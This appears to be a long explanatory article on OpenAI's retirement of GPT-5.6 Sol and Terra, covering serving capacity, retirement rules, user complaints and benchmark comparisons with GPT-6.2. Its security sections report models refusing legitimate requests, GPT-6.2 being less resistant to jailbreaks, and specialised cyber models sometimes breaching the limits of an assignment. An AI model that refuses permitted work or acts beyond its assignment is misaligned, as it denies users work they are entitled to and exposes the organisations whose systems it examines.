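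Four things are worth recording for each answer:

- **Accuracy.** Check facts, calculations and code against the saved answer or an outside source. A confident tone is easy to mistake for a correct answer.
- **Length.** Count the words, and note whether a shorter answer left out anything the reader needed.
- **Refusals.** Record them for both models. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.6's own safeguards sometimes block legitimate requests in biology and cybersecurity, so a refusal from the newer model is not necessarily a change.
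- **Format.** Check headings, tables and any structure another program has to read. A single extra sentence before a block of data can break software that expects only data.

When users compare the models on qualities such as tone, it helps to have someone else remove the model names and shuffle the answers first. Otherwise, people who already dislike the replacement, or are eager to try it, will find it hard to judge fairly.

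A small test can give a misleading result. Suppose the two models do equally well on 12 of 20 prompts, and the old one wins six of the other eight. If each win were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 29% of the time. For a seven-to-one split, the figure is about 7%. A close result is a reason to test more prompts, but one serious error in a medical or financial document can matter more than the overall count.

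If the new model does worse, users can try the next thinking level up and rewrite their instructions before giving up on it. Prompts written for GPT-5.6 may correct for habits that GPT-6.2 doesn't have. For example, a request to be brief may now make the answers too short.

Developers with many prompts can automate the comparison. OpenAI scheduled its Evals service to close on 30 November and directs Evals users to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool. OpenAI also offers a Codex skill, `$openai-docs`, that can change a project's code to use the recommended replacement, but someone still has to check the answers. Keeping the model name in a single setting makes it easy to go back to GPT-5.6 in the API if a problem appears after the switch.

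## OpenAI's reason: computing capacity and the two-generations rule

OpenAI explained the retirement of GPT-5.6 by saying it will "generally continue to retire models that are two generations back", according to TechRadar. It said this frees computing capacity "so more people can use our more capable models". That argument is reasonable, but OpenAI has not published figures showing how much capacity it will save. The rule matches the past year's GPT-5 retirements if one counts only the models that OpenAI offered in Chat.

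Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of OpenAI's notes, includes a fuller notice dated 23 November. OpenAI wrote that it was "targeting" 23 December, so the date could still move. Under the notice, Sol will stay available through Daybreak Blue, the cybersecurity service, and workspaces that need OpenAI to run their models in the United Arab Emirates will keep Terra for now. Releasebot first recorded the notice on 3 December, which may be why early press reports left out these exceptions.

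### How an extra model uses capacity

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. A company keeps all of them in the fast memory of specialised processors, usually GPUs, so that the model can answer at the speed of a conversation. A large model is too big for one processor, so each working copy takes up a group of them. Those processors can't serve a different model until the company loads new weights, which takes time.

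Servers process requests in batches to save computing capacity. To produce each token, the processors read the model's weights from memory, and one read can serve dozens of conversations almost as easily as one. A copy of the model with few users runs small batches, so each of its answers uses more capacity.

A little-used model also needs spare copies, because demand varies during the day, machines fail, and some customers want their requests processed in a particular country. Spare copies are a small fraction of the total for a popular model, but an unpopular model can have more spare copies than copies in use.

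OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes the same problem. It says a model that is efficient in isolation can still be expensive to serve if hardware sits idle or requests are badly distributed. OpenAI first routes each request by geography, available capacity and chip type. It then chooses a copy of the model based on how busy each copy is, how long the conversation is and whether a copy still holds earlier text from that conversation.

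This gets harder as OpenAI offers more models. On 4 December, OpenAI's help page listed eight models for paying users of Work and Codex: two from GPT-6.2, two from GPT-6.1, GPT-6 Astra and the three GPT-5.6 models. Removing Sol and Terra would leave six.

#### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company runs an old model and a new one. Each copy of either model uses eight processors, and total demand at the busiest hour is enough to fully occupy 100 copies. The old model gets 3% of the requests, enough work for three copies. But the company serves four regions and wants at least two copies of each model in every region, in case one fails, so it runs eight copies of the old model.

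The new model needs 97 copies to handle its requests, and the company runs 107 to keep 10% spare. The old model therefore uses 64 of the company's 920 processors, or 7%, to handle 3% of the requests.

Retiring the old model doesn't free all 64 processors, because its users' requests now go to the new model. Handling all the requests takes 100 copies of the new model, plus 10% spare. Those 110 copies use 880 processors, 40 fewer than before, which saves the company about 4% of its total.

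The result is different if the old model is popular. At 30% of requests it needs 33 copies including the spares, so the minimum of two per region no longer matters. Any saving then depends on how much processing each answer takes on the new model:

| Old model's share of requests | Processing per answer on the new model | Processors before | Processors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Same as the old model | 920 | 880 |
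| 30% | Same as the old model | 880 | 880 |
| 30% | 20% less | 880 | 832 |
| 30% | 20% more | 880 | 936 |

Retiring a model can therefore save hardware if the processors reserved for it are often idle, or if its users move to a model that needs less computation per answer. If the old model is busy and the new one needs the same amount of computation, the company saves no hardware. If the new one needs more, the company needs extra processors.

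#### GPT-5.6 will still need processors

The example assumes the company can switch the old model off completely. OpenAI can't do that with the version of Sol in Work and Codex, because developers use the same version through the API. It can run fewer copies, but it must keep enough to serve API customers wherever they are.

In the invented example, this could cancel the saving. Suppose API customers also use the old model a little, and their requests fit into the idle time of its eight copies. The company would have to keep those eight copies after the retirement, while the new model would still grow from 107 copies to 110, so the company would need 24 more processors instead of 40 fewer. OpenAI's API customers probably use Sol far more than this, so the number of copies would fall roughly in line with traffic.

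OpenAI's argument is stronger for Chat, because the conversational version of Sol used there is not in the API. If that version has its own weights, as seems likely, OpenAI could unload every copy of it after 23 December.

### Idle processors at Alibaba Cloud

Companies that host AI models can end up using their processors unevenly. *Aegaeon*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Alibaba Cloud and Peking University, reported that 17.7% of the GPUs in Alibaba Cloud's marketplace, which hosts many companies' models, served only 1.35% of the requests.

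The finding supports OpenAI's general point, but the same ratio is unlikely to apply to GPT-5.6. A marketplace offers a long list of models, many with hardly any users, whereas Sol was OpenAI's flagship until September.

The researchers also reduced the waste without withdrawing any models. Their system lets several models share a GPU and can switch between them partway through an answer. In a trial at Alibaba Cloud, it cut the number of GPUs needed for dozens of models from 1,192 to 213. Switching takes longer for larger models, so OpenAI might gain less from the method. Still, OpenAI has not explained why it prefers to deal with idle processors by retiring models rather than by sharing hardware.

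### What OpenAI has published about its costs

OpenAI's July post on efficiency is its most detailed public account of what it takes to run GPT-5.6. The company wrote that demand for its models was growing faster than its capacity, and that it had a billion active users and more than two million businesses as customers. At that scale, improving efficiency by a few percent would free up a large amount of hardware.

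The post includes two measured gains in inference:

- **Kernels.** These are the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a GPU. OpenAI used Sol, working in Codex, to rewrite and optimise them, and the company reported that the cost of serving its models fell by 20%.
- **Speculative decoding.** A small "draft" model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all at once, which is faster than producing them one by one. Sol ran hundreds of experiments to improve its own draft model. Token generation became more than 15% more efficient.

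OpenAI also credited better load balancing with a "dramatic" reduction in cost but gave no figure for it.

These improvements made GPT-5.6 cheaper to keep, which weakens the case for retiring it. But some of them have to be repeated for every model. A draft model predicts what one particular main model will write, and the best way to arrange work on the processors varies with the length of prompts and answers. A company with fewer models has less tuning to do. Saving engineering time may well have been a reason for the retirement, though OpenAI did not mention it.

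OpenAI has not published the most important figures, which are GPT-5.6's share of requests, the number of processors it uses, and the cost of an answer on either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6.2 Sol. The 20% and 15% gains are relative to the earlier state of OpenAI's systems, so they can't be used to compare the two models.

Indirect signs suggest that the new model's answers cost OpenAI less to produce. According to OpenAI's API notes for 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol produce fewer output tokens than their predecessors while doing better on demanding tasks. GPT-6.2 Sol's API price per token is also at most half that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither sign is conclusive, because prices include whatever margin OpenAI chooses, and the token comparison may be with GPT-6.1 Sol, the immediate predecessor in the API, rather than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both signs also concern the API version of the model, and Chat has its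 own version.

OpenAI has given such a figure before. In July, Axios reported that Altman had cited a 54% gain in Sol's token efficiency. An equivalent figure for GPT-6.2 Sol in ordinary chats would be strong evidence of whether the retirement saves capacity.

#### Who gets the freed capacity

OpenAI said the retirement would let "more people" use its better models. So far, however, GPT-6.2 Sol in Chat is limited to the same four paid plans as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could instead use the freed capacity to give those subscribers faster answers or higher limits, or to support a later release for everyone else.

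Something like this may have happened in October. OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 on the 14th. On the 29th, it doubled the Work and Codex allowance on its $100 and $500 Pro plans and cancelled a planned reduction for the $200 plan. OpenAI did not connect the two events, and new hardware or more efficient models could explain the higher limits equally well.

#### Why the share of users matters

OpenAI cited low usage when it explained earlier retirements, but not in its November explanation. In May, when it announced that it would retire o3 and GPT-4.5, it described them as "older models with limited usage" and said it wanted to serve its newer ones better. In January, it justified removing GPT-4o partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

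OpenAI has made no such statement about GPT-5.6. A low usage figure would have strengthened its case, though the lack of one doesn't prove that the model is still popular. As the invented example shows, closing an underused pool saves hardware even if the new model needs just as much computing power per answer. If a large share of subscribers still use GPT-5.6 Sol, the saving has to come from using less computing power per answer, and the retirement also disrupts more people.

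### The rule and the record

The table compares GPT-5.6 with earlier models. The release dates up to GPT-5.6 come mostly from endoflife.date, which tracks the API, so they could differ from the ChatGPT launch dates by a day or so. The tracker dates GPT-5.5 to 23 April, while MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.5 Claiming Agentic Coding and Research Gains* (2026) appeared on 24 April. The last column shows the number of days between a model's successor arriving in ChatGPT and the model being removed from it.

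| Model | Released | Leaves ChatGPT | Days available | Days after successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 26 June 2026 | 484 | 323 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 26 August 2026 (scheduled) | 497 | 384 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 119 | 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 12 June 2026 | 183 | 101 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 31 August 2026 (Codex) | 179 | 130 |
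| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 174 | 97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 23 December 2026 (planned) | 167 | 77 in Chat |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9 July 2026 | 23 December 2026 (planned) | 167 | 58 |

GPT-5.6 Sol will have been available for 167 days when OpenAI retires it, which is normal for a recent OpenAI model. GPT-5.1 was available for only 119 days. The three models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 were each available for slightly longer than GPT-5.6, and the time has shortened by four to seven days with each successive model. Subscribers will have had the conversational version of Sol for 139 days, because OpenAI introduced it on 6 August.

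The two-generations rule fits all the GPT-5 models in the table. By the time OpenAI retired GPT-5.1, it had released GPT-5.2 and then GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, which came out two days apart and filled different roles. It retired GPT-5.2 after those two models and GPT-5.5 had come out, and removed GPT-5.4 from Codex after releasing GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It retired GPT-5.5 a week after GPT-6 reached Chat. OpenAI's word "continue" is therefore fair, although it had not presented this as its rule in the earlier notices.

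GPT-4.5 and o3 are harder to explain this way. Both stayed available through GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, the GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 pair, and GPT-5.5. Paying users could reach them only through a settings menu, and OpenAI said few did. If OpenAI mainly wanted to avoid idle capacity, it should have retired rarely used models like these among the first, but it kept them more than twice as long as any GPT-5 model in the table. OpenAI may have thought they did something newer models did not, or it may have applied the two-generations rule only to models with a direct successor.

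#### Which models count as a generation

GPT-5.6 Sol is two generations behind in Chat, where GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 followed it, and three behind in Work and Codex, where OpenAI also released GPT-6.1. In Work and Codex, Sol was already two generations behind when GPT-6.1 Sol came out on 29 September, and OpenAI will have kept it for another 85 days by the time it retires the model.

Counting GPT-6.1 would also put GPT-6 two generations behind GPT-6.2 in Work and Codex. The rule would then call for retiring GPT-6 as well, which OpenAI has not announced. The November announcement makes more sense if OpenAI counts only the generations that reached Chat and applies that count to Chat, Work and Codex.

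The count changes again within a single tier:

- **Terra** has had one successor, GPT-6.1 Terra, because there was no GPT-6 Terra and there is no GPT-6.2 Terra. OpenAI is retiring it anyway.
- **Sol Pro** has also had one successor. OpenAI explains on its help page that the Pro level still uses GPT-6 Pro and that there is no GPT-6.2 Pro.
- **Luna** has had one successor too, GPT-6 Luna, and it will stay in Work and Codex.

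OpenAI is therefore going by the number in a model's name, with an exception for Luna. People who use Terra or Sol Pro will lose a model that is only one step behind the newest of its kind.

#### The earlier 90-day rule

OpenAI had described its practice differently in June, when it retired GPT-5.2 and wrote that models would "generally remain available in ChatGPT for 90 days after a successor is released." It had followed this practice with GPT-5.1. BGR's *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Week* (2025) reported at the launch of GPT-5.2 that paying users would keep GPT-5.1 for three months, and OpenAI removed it 90 days after the launch.

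GPT-5.6 Sol meets this standard in Work and Codex but not in Chat. GPT-6 Sol arrived in Work and Codex on 22 September, 92 days before the planned retirement, but reached Chat only 77 days before it. If OpenAI had allowed 90 days in Chat, GPT-5.6 Sol would have stayed there until 5 January 2027. GPT-5.6 Terra misses the standard by more than a month, since its retirement is planned for 58 days after the arrival of GPT-6.1 Terra.

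GPT-5.5 Instant was an earlier exception. OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 as a whole for 97 days after releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, but the Instant version had no successor on the Plus and Pro plans until the conversational Sol came out on 6 August. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 Instant 69 days later.

A period counted from "a successor" can be confusing, as the retirement of GPT-5.2 showed. OpenAI told Plus and Pro users in a June help page, *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, that GPT-5.2 Thinking would remain for 90 days after GPT-5.5 Thinking launched, or until about 22 July. OpenAI removed it on 12 June, 40 days earlier, having counted from the release of GPT-5.3 Instant in March.

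Users noticed the discrepancy. In *GPT-5.2 disappeared from ChatGPT without advance notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user asked whether the company had removed the model on purpose during a redesign of the model menu on 10 June. The user had relied on a shutdown date of 10 August in the developer documents, but that date applied to a chat variant of GPT-5.2 in the API, not to ChatGPT. Someone replied with the help page containing the 90-day promise, which was also wrong.

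The two-generations rule is easier to apply, but it guarantees no minimum time, because how long a model stays available now depends on how quickly OpenAI releases new ones. GPT-6.2 Sol began to reach Chat 47 days after GPT-6. If the next generation took another 47 days, it would arrive on 9 January, and GPT-6 would be two generations back. With 30 days' notice, GPT-6 would leave Chat on 8 February 2027, after 124 days. OpenAI has not announced such a retirement, but GPT-6 is probably the next model to be retired, which matters to subscribers who plan to move to it from GPT-5.6.

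### The older voice modes

OpenAI will also retire the Standard and Advanced modes of ChatGPT Voice, its spoken conversation feature, on 11 December, but for a different reason. Both modes predate GPT-Live, the voice model introduced in July. OpenAI wrote in the Ukrainian edition of its release notes on 10 November that the use of voice had almost doubled since July and that practically everyone who talks to ChatGPT now uses GPT-Live. Ending the old modes would let the company simplify Voice and concentrate on improving the new model.

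The notice period is 31 days, almost the same as for GPT-5.6. Live video and screen sharing are an exception and will keep using Advanced Voice until GPT-Live supports them.

OpenAI says almost no one will have to change how they use Voice on 11 December. The situation is different for people who still use GPT-5.6 Sol in Chat, who have had a newer model in the same menu for weeks and have not switched. Some may have left an old setting alone, and others may have compared the models and preferred Sol. OpenAI could estimate the size of each group from how often people change models, but it has published no figures for either.

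## Users' objections and the evidence on GPT-6.2 Sol

Some ChatGPT users objected to the retirement, mainly because they think GPT-5.6 Sol writes better than newer models or helps more with security research. OpenAI's tests partly support these objections. GPT-6.2 is worse than GPT-6 at following one kind of instruction that matters to writers, and it refuses legitimate requests slightly more often. It improved on most other measures. But OpenAI compared its new Chat model with GPT-6, not GPT-5.6, so the results don't show whether people who still use GPT-5.6 will be better or worse off.

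### Who objected

TechRadar quoted a few comments from X and Reddit. One user planned to cancel a Pro subscription because OpenAI's other models were "not even close to 5.6 on intelligence & nuance". Another called GPT-5.6 Sol the only model usable for cybersecurity research. Reddit users complained about GPT-6's "over-summarizations" and described GPT-5.6 as "the last great writing model". TechRadar didn't say how many comments it had read or how it chose which to quote.

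Infobae reported that "hundreds" of posts on X and Reddit had asked OpenAI to keep GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not explain how it counted them. The complaints it summarized are similar to those TechRadar quoted, so the two reports may draw on the same posts.

OpenAI hasn't said how many people still use GPT-5.6, so even an exact count of the people objecting would not show what share of users they are. If 500 different people posted, they would make up 0.5% of the model's users if 100,000 subscribers still choose it, but only 0.01% if five million do.

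The people who post are also not a random sample. A retirement notice attracts replies from people who are losing something, while subscribers happy with GPT-6.2 have little reason to reply. One person can post several times, and both sites show popular posts to more people. The posts also miss many objections, because most people who dislike a change never write about it. They are more useful as a list of specific complaints to check than as a measure of how many users object.

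Most of those complaints can't be about GPT-6.2 in Chat, because it began to reach Chat only on the day of the announcement. OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 there on 7 October, so some users had had it for almost seven weeks by then. The Reddit complaint about summaries names GPT-6. Two other users referred to OpenAI's "other models" or "new models", which could include GPT-6.2 Sol, as it had been in Work and Codex for six days. None of the comments in TechRadar's report mentions GPT-6.2 by name. Infobae described a complaint about too much summarising under a heading about GPT-6.2 Sol's style, but that complaint concerns GPT-6.

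### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 in Chat

OpenAI tested the conversational version of GPT-6.2 Sol against GPT-6. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a major GPT-6.2 upgrade* attributes the image and instruction results to OpenAI's release notes and internal testing. Clubic's *ChatGPT passe à GPT-6.2* adds results from the evaluation report OpenAI published with the model, including one in which GPT-6.2 did worse.

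| Test | GPT-6 | GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding images | 47.4% | 71.7% |
| Following especially difficult instructions | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Web research at Extra High | 54.4% | 64.5% |
| Specialist tasks at the lowest thinking level tested | 52% | 65% |
| Following safety policy in difficult conversations with under-18s | 77–80% | 91–94% |
| Departing from default behaviour when a user legitimately asks | 60.6% | 48.6% |

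The image test measures how well the model interprets photographs. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 is better at noticing small details, such as the text on a label or a symbol on a sign. The instruction test uses prompts that OpenAI designed to be hard to follow, and the score is the share of them that the model followed.

OpenAI tested web research with an internal version of BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«أوبن إيه آي» تطلق «GPT-6.2» لتحسين فهم الصور وتنفيذ التعليمات المعقدة*, GPT-6.2 beat GPT-6 at all four thinking levels. The published scores are for Extra High, the top level, which Plus subscribers can't choose in Chat, so their scores will probably differ.

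Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026) and RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI запускає GPT-6.2* both explain that the safety tests concern young users. The tests measured compliance with OpenAI's policy in challenging conversations about emotional reliance on AI, disordered eating, age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. On emotional reliance, for example, compliance rose from 77.1% to 94.3%. Unwire.hk reported the figures without mentioning age, which makes them easy to misread. The improvement is substantial for teenagers and their parents, but it has little bearing on an adult's complaint about writing or security research.

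#### Why hard tests can exaggerate an improvement

Companies often build difficult tests from cases that an existing model got wrong. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report it published with the model, describes such tests and warns that their error rates don't represent average use.

Such a test can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose an old model and a new one each get 10% of questions wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test made up only of the old model's mistakes, the new model would get about 90% right, even though it is no more accurate overall.

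This may account for part of GPT-6.2's improvement in factual accuracy. Clubic reports that hallucinations, or invented facts, fell considerably on prompts where users had previously reported errors. Results on other factual questions were mixed, and error rates in medicine, law and finance stayed close to those of GPT-6 Sol. Subscribers who already check medical or legal answers therefore still have reason to do so with the new model.

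#### Two journalists' trials

Informal trials suggest that the improvements are sometimes hard to notice. For TechRadar's *ChatGPT claims it's much better at understanding photos now*, a journalist gave GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 the same holiday photos. Both recognised the Portuguese town of Cascais, partly from its paving, but GPT-6.2 also picked out a gull's yellow legs and answered more confidently. Both mistook a rock arch in Biarritz, France, for one in Portugal, though GPT-6.2 offered western France as an alternative. The journalist did not find GPT-6.2 noticeably more useful for identifying locations.

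TechRadar's *OpenAI says GPT-6.2 is better at following complicated instructions in ChatGPT* describes a successful test of the model. The writer asked GPT-6.2 to plan five dinners for two people on a $65 budget, without dairy or seafood, each taking less than 30 minutes. Wednesday's meal had to use Monday's leftovers. The writer then added that Wednesday's dinner had to be portable and eaten cold, without repeating the other conditions. GPT-6.2 kept the chicken wraps it had already planned, now to be packed cold, and didn't change the other dinners. The test was a single conversation and didn't include GPT-5.6, so it shows that GPT-6.2 can handle such a request but not that GPT-5.6 would have failed.

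### Comparisons that include GPT-5.6

OpenAI's Chat tests compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so an improvement in them doesn't by itself show that GPT-6.2 is better than GPT-5.6. That follows only for tasks on which GPT-6 was at least as good as GPT-5.6. Some users say GPT-6 was worse at writing, and if so, GPT-6.2 may have recovered only part of the loss.

Filling the gap with scores from other tables can be misleading. In September, OpenAI gave the version of GPT-5.6 Sol in the API, Work and Codex a score of 90.4% on BrowseComp. GPT-6.2's November score in Chat, 64.5%, comes from OpenAI's internal version of the test, on which GPT-6 scored 54.4%. The difference between the September and November scores does not mean that the new model is far worse at searching the web.

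Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index is the nearest thing to an independent comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.9 in September, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 in November at its Max setting, against a median of 44 for similar models. The two scores are comparable only if they come from the same edition of the index, because Artificial Analysis changes the tests from time to time and a harder set would lower every model's score.

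Both index scores are also for the API versions. They are more relevant to programmers choosing a model for Codex than to people who write with Sol in Chat.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Sol outscored GPT-6 Astra on LifeVal, a test of challenging everyday tasks, at about one-seventh of the cost. GPT-6 Astra had beaten GPT-5.6 Sol on the September tests, so GPT-6.2 Sol is probably better than GPT-5.6 Sol at many everyday tasks. This evidence is indirect, because the launch post compares GPT-6.2 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and has no LifeVal score for GPT-5.6. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was very small on some tests.

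### Writing and nuance

Complaints about writing are the hardest to judge from published scores, because people want different things from prose. A novelist may value an unusual phrase that a lawyer would remove. OpenAI says in its launch post that GPT-6.2 Sol "writes clearly and naturally" and that many of its employees use the model by default. The post includes no score for prose, and it concerns the version in Work, Codex and the API.

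The best evidence for the complaint is GPT-6.2's lower score on departing from default behaviour. OpenAI trains its models to follow certain defaults, such as giving both sides of a controversial question, unless a user asks for something else. A user preparing for a debate, for example, may want only one side. On tests of legitimate requests like this, GPT-6.2 did what the user wanted 48.6% of the time, down from 60.6% for GPT-6. Clubic explains that the new model is more likely to add opposing arguments even when the task doesn't call for them.

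This could matter to anyone who writes speeches, opinion articles or fiction. It might also explain why people disagree about nuance, since a reader who wants a balanced explanation may think GPT-6.2's extra arguments add nuance, while a speechwriter may think they weaken the speech.

However, GPT-6.2 is better than GPT-6 at following instructions to rewrite a text, which is much of what people mean by help with writing. It may do better than before at shortening a letter while keeping the tone, but worse at writing a one-sided letter.

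Neither result includes GPT-5.6, so the user who called it the last great writing model could be right about both GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, or only about GPT-6.

### Too much summarising

The complaint about summaries is more specific and therefore easier to test. An answer summarises too much if it leaves out something the reader needed, such as an important exception. Length alone doesn't show whether an answer has done this.

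Users who preferred GPT-5.6 Sol weren't necessarily asking for long answers. They were comparing GPT-6 with the Chat version of Sol, which OpenAI had tuned in August to be more focused.

Intelligent UI may have contributed to the complaint, since it can replace paragraphs with diagrams or side-by-side comparisons. GPT-6 can also begin answering while it is still thinking or using tools, and add more findings later. A reader who stops early, or who wanted continuous prose, could mistake the result for a summary. OpenAI has not said that Intelligent UI omits anything from answers.

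GPT-6.2 scores better on difficult instructions, so users who found that GPT-6 over-summarised should have more success with prompts such as "keep every date and every exception". But the score doesn't measure what the model does when a user gives no instructions about detail, which is probably when most people notice over-summarising.

GPT-6.2 Sol uses fewer output tokens, but its answers aren't necessarily shorter, because those tokens include the model's reasoning, most of which users don't read.

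A simple test would separate brevity from omission:

1. Choose a long document and mark 20 facts that a reader would need from it.
2. Ask both models for a 300-word summary and count how many of the facts each one includes.
3. Ask again without setting a length, and count both the facts and the words.

If GPT-6.2 includes as many facts as GPT-5.6 at 300 words but fewer when no length is set, it can summarise well but writes too little by default, and users could fix this by asking for more detail. If it includes fewer facts even at 300 words, it is selecting the wrong material, and a longer answer would only partly help.

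### Cybersecurity research

How useful a model is to a security researcher depends on what it can do and which requests its safeguards allow. The newer models are more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but they won't necessarily help with more of a researcher's work.

#### What the models can do

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity, below the top level, Critical. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, well above GPT-5.6 Sol.

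OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes Astra and Sol as the most capable models it has released for cybersecurity tasks. Both meet the Critical threshold. The separate version in Chat does too, according to GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. The user who wrote that no new model came close to GPT-5.6 Sol was almost certainly wrong if they meant technical ability.

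#### What the safeguards allow

The same claim is more plausible if the user meant the help a researcher actually gets. At launch, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security flaws, and blocked requests to create exploits. After finding that the GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's rules), it changed which requests they refuse. It also added filters for some security requests, as the Romanian news report *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) noted.

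GeekWeek says the Chat version has equivalent cybersecurity safeguards. It also reports a slight rise in needless refusals on difficult test prompts, and Clubic found the same in OpenAI's general safety results. Neither gives a figure for cybersecurity alone.

But the standard GPT-5.6 was already very restrictive. OpenAI tested how often its models would complete higher-risk security requests, such as linking several flaws into one attack or bypassing a login. The standard version completed 1.5% of them, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model built on Sol, completed 95%. The difference is too large to come from skill alone, since standard Sol is a strong security model.

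A researcher who found ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol useful therefore probably either had special access or was doing less sensitive work, such as explaining a known flaw or reviewing code. Running the 1.5% test on GPT-6.2 Sol would reveal little, because the score could hardly go lower. A better test would give each model routine defensive requests and count how many it refuses and how many it answers correctly.

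In contrast to the users' complaint, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* warns that with GPT-6.2, OpenAI began selling the general public abilities it had reserved for vetted security teams two weeks earlier. It concludes that banks must assume attackers have the same tools as defenders. The warning is reasonable as a description of what the model can do, but an attacker would still have to get past the safeguards, which are also a likely reason for a legitimate researcher's requests to fail.

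#### Access for approved defenders

OpenAI's answer to this problem is Daybreak, a programme that gives verified security professionals access to models with fewer restrictions. It has two tiers:

- **Daybreak Blue** is the tier that will keep GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers of Codex Security Cloud, which scans software projects for flaws and proposes fixes, can also use its models, but only inside that product.
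- **Daybreak Red** is the higher tier. GPT-5.6-Cyber is available only through it.

OpenAI has since introduced a successor, GPT-6 Cyber, for selected partners, company security teams and other trusted defenders. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, all of which Mozilla classed as high-severity.

Business Today also reports a test of whether the two specialised models keep to the limits of an assignment. GPT-6 Cyber did so 99.93% of the time and GPT-5.6-Cyber 94.49%. The newer model therefore breached the limits about once in 1,400 attempts, and the older one about once in 18. This gives companies that let a model examine their systems a strong reason to prefer GPT-6 Cyber.

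After the retirement, security researchers with Daybreak access can keep a version of GPT-5.6 or apply for a stronger model, but independent researchers and students who rely on ordinary subscriptions can do neither without approval. OpenAI says it is working to expand the programme, which would help them if it accepts people outside large organisations.

### Whether GPT-6.2 is stable enough

A new model can also worry people who have built habits around the old one, even if it scores higher on average. Infobae reports that some users find GPT-5.6 Sol more reliable, but only for cybersecurity. Neither its report nor TechRadar's gives an example of GPT-6.2 behaving erratically in Chat, which is unsurprising given how recently it arrived.

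Reliability can mean giving equally good answers when someone repeats a request, which OpenAI's published percentages don't measure. A model that follows instructions in 78.1% of difficult prompts might always succeed on about four-fifths of them and always fail on the rest, or it might succeed about four times in five on every prompt. A user could learn to avoid the problem prompts in the first case, but would have to check every answer in the second. Running each prompt ten times on both models would show which pattern each is closer to.

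It can also mean that the model doesn't change from month to month. According to GeekWeek, OpenAI's safety assessment refers to the Chat model as GPT-6.2 "(version of 23 November)", so later versions could have the same name. Keeping GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT would not guarantee subscribers an unchanging model either, since OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-5.6 Sol in Chat four weeks after its release.

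### A blind test of the writing complaint

A large blind comparison could settle the complaint about writing. As in a private trial, the prompts should come from users' own work and the answers should be shown without model names.

In such a study, each participant could choose 20 writing requests from past chats. A research assistant would run each request on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 in Chat, at the same thinking level, and copy both answers into plain text so that the layout doesn't reveal the model. A coin toss would decide which answer comes first. The participant would then pick the answer they would rather use and note whether either left out something important.

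Heavy users may recognise GPT-5.6's style even without a label. At the end of the test, the researchers should ask participants to guess which model wrote each answer. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the test wasn't really blind.

The assistant has to collect the GPT-5.6 answers before 23 December, but the judging can happen later, since it needs only the saved text.

#### How many judgments it takes

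A small study could easily miss a real preference. Suppose users truly prefer one model 55% of the time and the other 45%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists, which they call 80% power. They also accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The number of judgments, n, is then approximately:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 780

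The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 0.5 measures how much individual judgments vary if there is no preference, and the square root measures how much they vary if the split is 55–45. The 0.05 at the end is the difference between 55% and 50%. With about 780 judgments, one model would have to win roughly 418 for the result to count as a real difference.

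The necessary number falls quickly as the preference gets stronger:

| True preference | Independent judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 52–48 | About 4,900 |
| 55–45 | About 780 |
| 60–40 | About 190 |
| 70–30 | About 47 |

If GPT-5.6 Sol were as much better as some users say, fewer than 50 judgments would probably be enough to show it. But a study with 100 judgments would detect a 55–45 preference only about one time in seven, so a finding of "no significant difference" from a study of that size would be weak evidence that the models write equally well.

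The figures assume that participants always choose a winner. If participants call a fifth of the pairs a tie and the researchers exclude those pairs, the researchers need about 975 pairs to get 780 decisions.

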